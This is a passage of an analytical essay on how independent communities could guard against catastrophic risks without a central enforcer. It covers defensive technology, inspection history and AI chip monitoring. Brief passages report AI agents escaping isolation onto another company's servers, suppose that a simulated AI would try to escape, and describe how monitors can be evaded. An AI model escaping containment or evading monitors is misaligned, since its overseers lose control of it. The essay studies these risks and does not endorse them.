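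They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which never produced the complete shield it was meant to. That failure is good evidence about missile defence, but not about air filters or software updates. Whether defenders have the advantage has to be settled separately for each technology, so a domain could be safe from its neighbours' pathogens and still have no defence against their missiles.

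Defensive technology can even make war more likely. Deterrence requires both sides to remain vulnerable, because a state that could block retaliation might risk striking first. The superpowers limited their missile defences for this reason in 1972, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a similar understanding against fortifying AI data centres. An archipelago that relied on both defensive technology and mutual threats would have to decide what domains could protect, since putting a weapons laboratory under a mountain would threaten other domains in a way that filtering the air in schools would not.

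Even with defensive technology, domains would have to do some things together, such as sharing warnings and paying for protection in poor communities. The technology may also conflict with how some communities want to live. A domain that has given up modern technology can't run disease sensors or update software without changing its character. It would have to accept the risk or depend on its neighbours for protection.

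### Attack and defence between star systems

Distance alone might make domains in space safer. In a video on war in space, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge considers two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by one civilisation that has reached the limits of technology, and concludes that a defender who prepares in advance has a strong advantage.

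The most frightening weapon is a laser powered by all the stars of a galaxy, which might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. At that power, the roughly 10³² joules needed to blow the Earth apart would arrive in about a thousandth of a second. The victims would get no warning, since the beam would arrive as soon as any light that could reveal it. But attackers 2.5 million light-years away would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star would be by then, but a habitat that kept changing its orbit at random could be almost anywhere.

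A solid projectile moving close to the speed of light can steer towards its target as it approaches. But because it is slower than light, the defenders might have up to about 250,000 years of warning if it travels at 90% of light speed. They need only push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. An invasion fleet is at a greater disadvantage because it has to slow down at the end. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge explaining that the ships must carry their own braking fuel and spend energy accelerating it. Wiblin adds that the exhaust would be visible to the defenders for thousands of years.

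If this is correct, most galaxies would stay with whoever settled them first, and conquest would seldom be worthwhile. Someone who cared more about destroying the other side than about gaining anything might still attack.

Stone's opinion has moved in the same direction. Stone's post of 18 June 2025 relied partly on the possibility that advanced technology favours attackers. In 2026, Stone wrote that basic physics probably gives defenders the advantage, but that the size of this advantage is important and hard to determine. The size matters because an attacker with enough resources can still win. If attackers need ten times the resources of defenders, a domain with twenty times its neighbour's resources can still conquer it.

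Writers have also argued about whether independent settlements would be hostile. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres, calls his "Hobbesian picture" of settled space largely flawed. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people with no common power over them live in a condition of war. The reply also warns that taking such pictures too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

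Millidge's point about galaxies may not reassure domains that are closer together, because the defender's advantage grows with distance. Neighbouring stars may be only about four light years apart, and a projectile travelling that far at 90% of light speed would arrive about five months after the light from its launch. Domains on one planet get no benefit from distance, and Wiblin himself describes a species on a single planet as about as vulnerable as it could be.

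Each defending civilisation in this analysis also acts as one unit. It scatters its people among billions of moving habitats and watches the whole galaxy for self-replicating probes that might have got through. If those habitats were independent domains, they would need somebody to coordinate the watch and destroy any probes found. So the analysis may show that two galaxies can live without a common guardian, but it assumes that each galaxy already has something like one.

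### Distance and permanent separation

Distance can also make an accident less serious. If a machine takes 10,000 years to reach the next settlement, people there have a long time to prepare, provided someone warns them. But vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so moving further away would only delay its arrival.

One commenter on Stone's 2025 post hoped that fast spacecraft could solve even this. If two of them fly in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, the gap between them seems to grow at nearly twice that speed, so the commenter thought that nothing that destroyed one could catch the other. Another commenter pointed out that speeds don't add this way. Two craft that leave home in opposite directions, each at 70% of light speed, move at about 94% of light speed relative to each other, so light from one can still reach the other.

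The expansion of the universe could separate domains permanently, because very distant regions move apart so fast that light can never cross the gap. The same commenter said this would take about 20 billion years, a figure that came from an AI chatbot and that another participant thought seemed accurate. Before then, the only people to survive a bubble of vacuum decay might be a thin shell of travellers fleeing outwards as it consumed everything behind them.

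Complete separation is the only alternative that makes a guardian unnecessary for every kind of threat. It would also make a guardian impossible, since no inspector or army could cross the gap. People could not trade with other domains, visit relatives there, help a neighbouring domain in trouble, or leave for another domain if they were unhappy in their own. Stone's main objection is that the energy used to move stars apart could have supported happy lives instead.

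The years before separation are dangerous in a different way. One of the commenters recalls an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be a point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control it. Mars is far enough away to be hard to govern, but a colony there would still be close enough to harm Earth.

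### A cap on each domain's resources

Stone suggests finding the smallest amount of resources that would let a civilisation start a catastrophe across the galaxy, and allowing nobody to own that much. Below that limit, domains could perhaps do whatever they liked, including any research, without anyone having to judge their projects one by one. This could work well for vacuum decay or strange matter if producing either took the energy of many stars.

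Going without a common enforcer would not work against threats that take few resources to make. A self-replicating spacecraft can start small and gather its own materials, and an ordinary laboratory may be enough to make a pathogen.

AI is somewhere in between. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because the computing power used to build an AI predicts its capability. They report a correlation of over 95% between computing power and scores on standard tests. But better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI halved every year, a cap set at half the dangerous amount would fail after one year, and a cap at a thousandth of it after about ten. Somebody would have to keep lowering the limit, and domains would have to give up chips they had legally owned each time.

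Domains could also pool their resources. If each domain is capped at a tenth of the dangerous amount, ten friendly domains could reach it together. Stone therefore expects the enforcer to draw borders around resources as well as monitor communications. A cap may spare people many inspections and arguments about particular technologies, but it needs a very strong enforcer.

### Life in simulated worlds

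Simulations such as Yampolskiy's personal universes could also serve as a safety measure. Stone considers a future in which people live well inside virtual worlds and cannot affect anything outside them. They could build bombs and plagues, or fill a simulated planet with mining machines, and at worst the planet would have to be reset. An unlimited variety of communities could exist with much less risk to one another.

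The safety of a simulated domain depends entirely on the barrier between the simulation and the computers that run it. In July 2026, OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, but they reached another company's servers. People in a simulation might build a much more capable AI, which would have a strong reason to try to escape if its goals required anything from the physical world. A domain's freedom to develop AI would therefore still need a limit.

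Somebody also has to supply the electricity, repair the machines and protect them from everyone who stayed outside. Whoever does this can watch the inhabitants, change their world or switch it off, and the inhabitants can do nothing in return. Simulated domains can differ as much as people like, but they have no independence. If digital minds cannot be conscious, as the philosopher David Pearce suspects, people could enter these worlds only by connecting their biological brains, which would still need protection.

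### The same AI in every domain

Finally, every domain could have the same trusted AI. Stone suggests sending identical AIs to every star system so that they all behave predictably, and updating them from a central location when people discover a new danger or improve their moral theories. If the AI refuses to help with a catastrophic experiment in one domain, it refuses in all of them, so there is no need to send an army between the stars to prevent the experiment.

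Whether domains should share one AI design depends on how far the damage from a flawed AI could spread. Imagine 1,000 domains, each with its own AI and an independent 0.1% chance that the AI has a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one AI is flawed is about 63%. If all the domains share one design, the chance of a flaw is only 0.1%, but then every domain has it. The expected number of flawed domains is one in both cases. Sharing is much safer if one flawed AI could destroy every domain. If a flawed AI would ruin only its own domain, separate designs are better, because almost all the others would probably survive.

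How much this would reduce variety among domains depends on what the AI controls. If it ran every society according to the same moral theory, there would be little point in having domains. Its job could be much narrower, such as blocking work on a short list of weapons while each community made its own laws on everything else. Even a narrow AI would need to see that work and be able to stop it, which makes it a guardian with a copy in every domain. People would also have to agree on who builds it. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that nations will train advanced AI to favour their own interests, and a domain that suspected this would have good reason to refuse the AI or its next update.

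### Using several protections together

Premise 3 is most doubtful when domains combine these measures. Suppose an archipelago would face a 1% chance of disaster each year without protection, but has three independent protections that each stop 90% of disasters. One disaster in 1,000 would get through all three, and the chance of a disaster in a century would fall from 63% to about 0.1%, which many people would call reliable protection.

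But the protections would have to fail for unrelated reasons. If 1% of disasters could defeat all three, the chance of such a disaster is about 1% in a century and about 10% over 1,000 years. An intelligent attacker would look for ways to cause one, and vacuum decay might be one. Domains that face only pathogens and software attacks could therefore have a fair chance of managing with good defences and loose alliances. If one cheap and unstoppable technology exists, they would need somebody to prevent its use.

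| Alternative | Deliberate attack | Accident | AI out of control | Vacuum decay | Who does the guardian's work, or what domains give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Yes, if the attacker is known and wants to survive | Only by encouraging care | No | No | Each domain protects itself |
| Mutual sabotage | Yes, among a few rational powers | If rivals notice the danger in time | If rivals notice the danger in time | Only if preparations are visible | The strongest domains spy on the rest and disrupt their work |
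| Coalition | Yes, except perhaps by its strongest members | If members detect it and agree to act | If it passes through a stage they can interrupt | Only if preparations are visible | The members jointly, who become a guardian if they succeed |
| Defensive technology | Good prospects against disease, poor against missiles | Partly, without knowing the source | Partly | No | Domains share warnings; some must accept technology they dislike |
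| Distance | Helps scattered and prepared civilisations | Gives time to respond | Gives time to respond | No | Each civilisation must still police itself |
| Permanent separation | Yes, once complete | Yes, once complete | Yes, once complete | Yes, once complete | Nobody; domains give up all contact |
| Resource cap | Only if the weapon needs more than the cap | Only if the accident needs more than the cap | Weakly, as algorithms improve | Yes, if it takes enough energy | A strong enforcer of the cap |
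| Simulated worlds | Yes, while the barrier holds | Yes, while the barrier holds | Doubtful | Yes, for people inside | Whoever runs the computers; domains give up independence |
| Same AI everywhere | Yes, if the AI works | Mostly, if the AI works | Blocks rival AIs, but a shared flaw affects every domain | Yes, if the AI recognises the danger | The AI and whoever updates it; domains give up some diversity |

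## What a guardian must inspect, and how far inspection works

Whether the guardian is a coalition, a few strong domains or the same AI everywhere, it cannot stop a project it doesn't know about. Premise 4 of the argument for a guardian is that the enforcer must see inside domains, so it needs a right to inspect them without needing their consent each time. How far inside it must look depends on the technology. Outsiders can photograph a missile base from space, but a laboratory that grows a pathogen may look exactly like one that makes vaccines.

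### Ways to look inside a domain

A satellite could count the mining machines in the open and watch the ore trucks leave. It couldn't show whether the buried cable still worked, or whether an engineer indoors was testing a machine that ignored it. To find out, somebody would have to go in, read the mine's records and talk to the staff. Inspectors could do this in several ways:

- *Visits to declared sites.* The domain lists its mines and workshops, and inspectors check that what they find there matches the list.
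- *Searches of undeclared sites.* Inspectors go to a place the domain has not mentioned, such as a shed in a remote valley, because a photograph or an informant has made them suspicious.
- *General surveillance.* Inspectors watch people's purchases, messages and travel. They need no earlier suspicion, but nearly everyone they watch has nothing to do with mining machines.
- *Control of key materials.* Inspectors keep track of something that every such project needs and few people can make. If each machine required a bearing from a single factory, they could count bearings and ignore almost everything else.

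Visits to declared sites are the easiest to do well, because inspectors can check a sample. If the owners have falsified a fraction *f* of their records, an inspector who checks *k* of them at random will miss all the false ones with a probability of about

(1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the mine's records are false, checking 60 at random leaves only about a 5% chance of missing them all, whether there are 2,000 records or two million. But a sample of any size will miss a machine that the owners never listed.

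### The plan to own the uranium

In January 1946, a US State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. They first tried to design an inspection system. After seven weeks, they concluded unanimously that a ban enforced by inspection alone offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare". Their document, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

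The main difficulty was dual use. Making fuel for a power station involves much the same steps as making explosive for a bomb, so inspectors would see identical factories and have to judge what the owners intended.

Inspection would also take an enormous amount of work. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

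Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. An agency that only policed others would soon fall behind, and able scientists would not want to join it. The consultants thought the job might attract the kind of man who had joined the squads that hunted for illegal alcohol during Prohibition.

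Finally, inspection would leave countries competing with each other. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, even if the neighbour was innocent.

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence. Inspectors would still look for illegal activity, mainly secret mining. Because only the authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. The group called this a "red light" and wanted such signals to come early enough for other countries to act.

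The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits occurring only in special geological conditions. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They wanted to control thorium too, because anyone who had some uranium could use it to turn thorium into a nuclear explosive.

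The consultants thought people might never reproduce on Earth the fusion of light atoms that powers the sun, but the United States exploded a bomb that used fusion in 1952. However, a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so a country without uranium still could not build one.

Controlling a scarce material can spare inspectors from having to judge people's intentions. This would be very useful against the mining machines if they needed the special bearing, but useless if they could make every part from ordinary rock. Pathogens have no equivalent of uranium, because a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample. Another major drawback of this kind of control is that the guardian would have to run the industry it was meant to inspect.

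Nobody has tried full international ownership. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Soviet critics said the authority would be an international trust dominated by the United States. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

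Countries eventually settled for a system closer to the inspections the consultants had distrusted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. They run their own reactors, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, including three that never joined the treaty and North Korea, which joined and then left. That is probably fewer than the consultants would have predicted, but inspection is only one reason. Alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many governments.

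The IAEA inspects with far fewer people than the 1946 estimate implies. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility. If the 300 inspectors at the diffusion plant each worked 200 days a year, they would spend 60,000 days at that plant alone. The IAEA saves time by relying on cameras, seals and each country's own accounts, but seals and accounts cover only what the country has declared.

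### Iraq's undeclared programmes

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They reported nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to make material for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could now go almost anywhere. In June, a team reached a military base as trucks were leaving with equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors took photographs. In September, inspectors found documents about the bomb programme, and Iraqi officials kept the team in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not let it leave with the papers.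 Over the next few years, the IAEA dismantled the nuclear programme, and a separate United Nations commission supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

The biological weapons were much harder to find. The main factory, Al Hakam, had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but when inspectors visited in 1991, Iraqi officials told them it made animal feed. Inspectors made progress several years later by asking foreign companies about their sales to the country. Iraq had bought about 40 tonnes of the growth medium that laboratories use to feed bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. It admitted in July 1995 to making biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan the following month.

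Inspections in Iraq showed that inspectors must be able to look beyond what a domain declares and check its account with people outside it. Even then, they can visit a weapons factory without recognising it. Iraq was also an unusually favourable case, because it had just lost a war and other countries refused to trade normally with it until it complied. An archipelago could not count on such pressure against a domain that had done nothing wrong.

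### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provided for no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

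In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible, and outsiders argued about the cause for over a decade. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. Scientists who then visited the city found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

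A ban without inspection can leave a huge programme almost undisturbed. Even after an accident in the Soviet Union killed dozens of people, outsiders could not be sure what was happening because they could not look inside the laboratory. But the Soviet Union was a closed country, and a group of small, open communities might find it harder to keep such a secret.

The exit right could help expose hidden weapons, because someone who objects to a weapon can leave the domain and tell its neighbours. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mostly from people who had worked in it, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. But a community founded to build such a weapon would choose its members carefully, and it could keep most of them from learning what the laboratory was for.

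Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty. In 2001, the United States rejected their draft, partly because American officials thought inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose the trade secrets of honest drug companies.

### Iran and the lost count

Inspectors can also lose knowledge they already have. Before June 2025, the IAEA could measure Iran's most worrying stock of uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the stock was 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said it could be enough for up to ten bombs. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month.

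Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not verified Iran's stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report to its board published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that a country cannot suspend its duties under its safeguards agreement. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the deal over on 20 November.

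Inspectors returned for a time. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that it had inspected many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged. A second war began in February 2026. By November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency about the plant one day before inspectors were due to visit, and the bombing began on the day of the planned visit. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, though diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels. Satellites have photographed vehicles near the tunnels, but no photograph can show whether the plant contains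 uranium.

The agency therefore cannot say that Iran has kept all its material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It also cannot say that Iran has diverted any, and Tabnak stresses that the agency's report does not prove diversion. In September 2026, Grossi told the board that the agency had been "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post. That month, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

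Iran and its critics explain the deadlock differently. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it wants assurance that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. In late November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and point out that inspectors have long been ready to return.

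Eslami also said that Iran had built underground because its enemies kept attacking, not because it had anything to hide. A government concealing a bomb programme would dig the same tunnels as one that only feared bombers, so an inspector outside can't tell the two apart.

Iran's case shows that a domain has little reason to cooperate with inspectors if it thinks their findings could help someone attack it. The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspectors' count of the uranium. Any domain that feared being punished by mistake would likewise have little reason to cooperate with a guardian that could both search and punish it.

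### Counting chips and computing power

Most proposals for controlling advanced AI focus on specialised chips, much as nuclear controls focus on uranium. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement relies heavily on such counting. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Developers could carry out runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

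Inspectors could ignore small clusters because these would take too long to reach the banned total. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need two years, while 1,600 would need about a week. Real training runs are usually two or three times slower, but this doesn't change the comparison. Inspectors would mainly have to find secret clusters with hundreds or thousands of chips, which is much easier than watching every computer.

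Chips already sold are harder to trace than new ones. Inspectors would have to use sales records to work out where they went, then search for any that the records don't account for. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building future chips so that they can report their location and stop working if somebody moves them without permission.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what people were doing with them. A developer can use the same data centre to train an AI in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. For a declared training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the system at regular intervals, then repeat the calculations for a few randomly chosen intervals on their own computers. If the results didn't match, the developer would have to explain why. Like the earlier sampling method, this one can't check a training run that inspectors don't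 know about.

Flexible hardware guarantees, which researchers proposed in 2025, would check an AI chip's work as it happens. Each chip would be sealed with a second processor in a case designed to resist tampering. The second processor could confirm that a training run stayed under the limit without revealing the developer's data or methods. Nobody has shown that such a device could withstand engineers from a rich country who had years to take one apart, as it would need to.

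| What inspectors want to know | Can they count it? | How they might find out |
|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | Yes | Records and visits at the few factories that make them |
| Chips already sold | Partly | Sales records, registration, searches |
| Large data centres | Mostly | Electricity use, heat, satellite photographs |
| Size of a declared training run | Yes, if the checks work | Repeating random parts, sealed monitoring devices |
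| Copies of a trained AI | No | Informants, or finding one in use |
| Better training methods | No | Interviews, informants, published research |
| What an AI would do if released | No | Tests, which can miss dangerous behaviour |

Someone can copy a trained AI onto a few storage drives and leave the original intact, whereas a thief who takes uranium leaves less behind. Ideas are harder still to control. To enforce the draft agreement's limits on research, inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The 1946 consultants thought nuclear inspectors would need to keep track of scientists and students, and took this as a reason not to rely on inspection.

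Inspectors with full access to a building may still not understand what they see there. OpenAI's own leaders missed the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, and an outside inspector could easily have missed them too.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

When guilty sites are rare, even a very accurate test mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose an archipelago has 10,000 laboratories and workshops, and people at 10 of them are secretly building a weapon. Inspectors test every site once, using a test that catches 99% of the guilty sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

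The test flags about 10 guilty sites. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 innocent ones, or about 100. The inspectors have about 110 alarms, and only one in eleven is real.

If people at only one site were building a weapon, about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The fewer sites in the archipelago that are building weapons, the less likely an alarm is to be real. The guardian would then have to explain to a hundred angry communities why it had searched them, and it might not have found a weapon.

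If the test wrongly flagged one innocent site in 1,000 instead of one in 100, about half of the alarms would be real. But inspectors often reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, and then they miss more of the guilty sites. The test in the example already has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the ten weapons. If it caught only 90% of the guilty sites, that chance would rise to about 65%.

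Inspectors could instead test the 110 flagged sites again. If the second test was equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about ten guilty sites and one innocent one. But the mistakes would seldom be unrelated. A vaccine factory might fail the first test because it had large fermentation tanks and bought a lot of growth medium, and would probably fail the second for the same reasons. Inspectors therefore need a second test that looks for something different, perhaps by taking samples inside the site.

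A false alarm led to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. United Nations inspectors had returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the American and British governments believed Iraq was hiding them, and invaded. An American-led search later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had no biological stockpile. Iraq's earlier lies and obstruction had made the suspicion reasonable, and no inspector could have proved that nothing was left anywhere in the country.

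A guardian can use inspection to find where to look more closely, but will often remain unsure about a particular site. Even with a better test, deciding what to do about that site would depend partly on which risks are acceptable.

### Monitors that limit what people learn

The alarms come from only about 1% of the sites. If a machine tested the sites and reported only the alarms, human inspectors would learn nothing about the other 99%. Several monitoring designs try to take advantage of this.

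Peterson and colleagues compare three styles of surveillance. In the first, a government watches everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. In the second, everyone watches everyone, including the government, which makes abuse easier to catch but leaves nobody any privacy. In the third, a network of automatic monitors reveals information to humans only when it meets conditions that people have agreed on in advance. Peterson and colleagues prefer the third style, though they expect it to be difficult to build.

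Their example of an early attempt is ThinThread, a system that William Binney developed at the National Security Agency, the American agency that intercepts communications. ThinThread encrypted information about individuals, which officials could read only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The agency cancelled the system shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later used a similar one without the filtering and encryption. Officials could therefore remove the privacy protection and keep the surveillance.

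Peterson and colleagues would guard against this by spreading the monitors among many parties. The monitors would also watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunctioned. Anyone could read the design. All parties would have to switch the system on at the same time, because whoever finished first might otherwise use it to attack.

Much depends on whether the monitors' software is secure. Peterson and colleagues' best example of a secure operating system core, seL4, has a mathematical proof of its security and withstood a team of experts who tried to break in. But the proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware behaves exactly as modeled. If a domain let monitors into every laboratory, the safety of all its secrets would depend on that assumption.

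In the *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone quotes Jacob Watts, who suggests a monitor that "instantly" deletes anything irrelevant it sees. The monitor would have little power of its own. If it noticed somebody trying to cause vacuum decay, for example, it would alert others, who would decide how to respond. Stone thinks the idea is practical with very advanced technology. Deleting the data would address one of Iran's worries, since an intruder who broke into the monitor would find almost nothing to steal.

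However, deletion can destroy evidence that inspectors later need. Inspectors in Iraq exposed the biological programme by examining purchases that were already several years old. A sale of growth medium is ordinary, so a monitor that kept only suspicious events would probably have deleted the record of each sale before anybody thought of adding them up. ThinThread's approach of keeping encrypted records avoids this problem, but a future government may find a way to read them.

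Someone also has to specify what automatic monitors of both kinds should look for. That is fairly easy for vacuum decay, if triggering it takes the energy of a star, or for a training run that uses more than a fixed number of operations. It is much harder for a pathogen nobody has seen before or a self-replicating machine built on a new principle. A human inspector might notice something odd and ask about it, but a monitor that deleted everything outside its list would discard the evidence before anyone saw it.

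Publishing the list would make this worse, since weapon-makers could design their projects to avoid every item on it. They could also run their own copy of the monitor and keep changing their plans until it stopped raising alarms. Keeping the list secret would prevent that, but then ordinary people couldn't check whether the monitors were also looking for political dissent or a forbidden religion. Publishing most of the list and keeping a few items secret might be a tolerable compromise, if someone outside the guardian could review the secret items.

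Somebody also has to add new dangers to the list, and each addition is a decision about what domains may not do. The mining community might accept a monitor that watched for broken cables, but it would be much less willing to accept one that reported every machine able to copy itself, because such a monitor would report the whole mine.

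## Deciding which risks to forbid

The mining community and its neighbours could agree that the machines have a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping this year and still disagree about whether to close the mine. Better monitors would not settle that disagreement. Under premise 5 of the argument for a guardian, the enforcer must judge which risks to forbid, so it would have to side with either the community or its neighbours.

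A guardian that only protects people's rights may still have to take sides on which risks to forbid. Nozick based his political theory on individual rights, and he found risk one of the hardest things to fit into it.

### Rights and risky acts

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* treats rights as a border around each person that nobody may cross without permission. This rule is clear when harm is certain, so a thief who takes even a penny has crossed the border. But a passing driver only might hit you, and Nozick can't find a principled point at which a chance of harm violates your rights.

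Nozick considers a rule based on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. An act would violate your rights if its expected harm to you reached a fixed amount, perhaps the size of the smallest harm that violates rights when it is certain to occur. But if taking a penny is a violation, so is imposing a one in a million chance of wrecking your $20,000 car, which has an expected cost of two cents, and hardly anybody could drive under such a rule. Nozick concludes that people who object to the stolen penny can't use it. He suggests that a better theory might not use a probability cutoff at all, but he knows of no satisfactory one.

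He is left with three ways to treat a risky act:

- Forbid it, and punish whoever does it even if nothing goes wrong.
- Allow it if whoever does it pays the people it actually harms.
- Allow it if whoever does it pays everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Paying only the victims is much easier to organise, but Nozick thinks it fails for acts that people fear. Suppose a man tells several people that he may break their arms next month and will pay $2,000 to anyone whose arm he breaks. They will all spend the month afraid, and those he doesn't injure will get nothing for their fear. A society may therefore forbid acts that would frighten people even if they expected full compensation, which probably includes running a plague laboratory next door to them.

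Small risks also add up. A thousand acts may be frightening together even if each is too unlikely to hurt you to worry about. Forbidding them all would be excessive, so somebody has to choose which to forbid. Nozick suggests that people might allow mines and railways because they are valuable, but forbid playing Russian roulette on passers-by even if it were no more dangerous. He admits that a world without a state has no central body able or entitled to make such choices.

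An archipelago would face the same difficulty. If its members will accept a total annual risk of disaster of 1 in 1,000, they can allow about ten projects that each carry an annual risk of 1 in 10,000. If fifty domains apply, the guardian could rank the projects by usefulness, draw lots or sell permits, and each method would favour different domains. Nozick admires a proposal by J. H. Dales to sell transferable rights to pollute, but he points out that somebody must still decide how much pollution to allow in total.

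### One project and four verdicts

Suppose a domain wants to study a deadly virus in order to cure a disease that is killing its own people. The research would save 200,000 of them. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing the virus, which would kill all one billion people in the neighbouring domains. The expected number of deaths outside is

1/10,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000

Everyone means well and everyone accepts these figures. The guardian has to allow the project or forbid it.

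*Adding up lives* favours the project, since it saves twice as many people as it can be expected to kill. But the two numbers would be equal if the chance of release were 1 in 5,000, and scientists have misjudged the risks of dangerous experiments by more than a factor of two. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit and the people who bear the danger. If 1,000 domains ran similar projects, they would save 200 million of their own people, but there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one virus would escape and kill a billion others.

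*An outsiders' veto* would stop it. Each outsider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, about the same as an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. Many might accept that risk to help 200,000 sick neighbours, but a single refusal is enough, and somebody among a billion people will refuse. The veto prevents a domain from risking outsiders' lives for its own benefit, but it gives the patients no veto over the decision to let them die. If any outsider could block any risk, it would also be impossible to build a dam or fly an airliner over a border.

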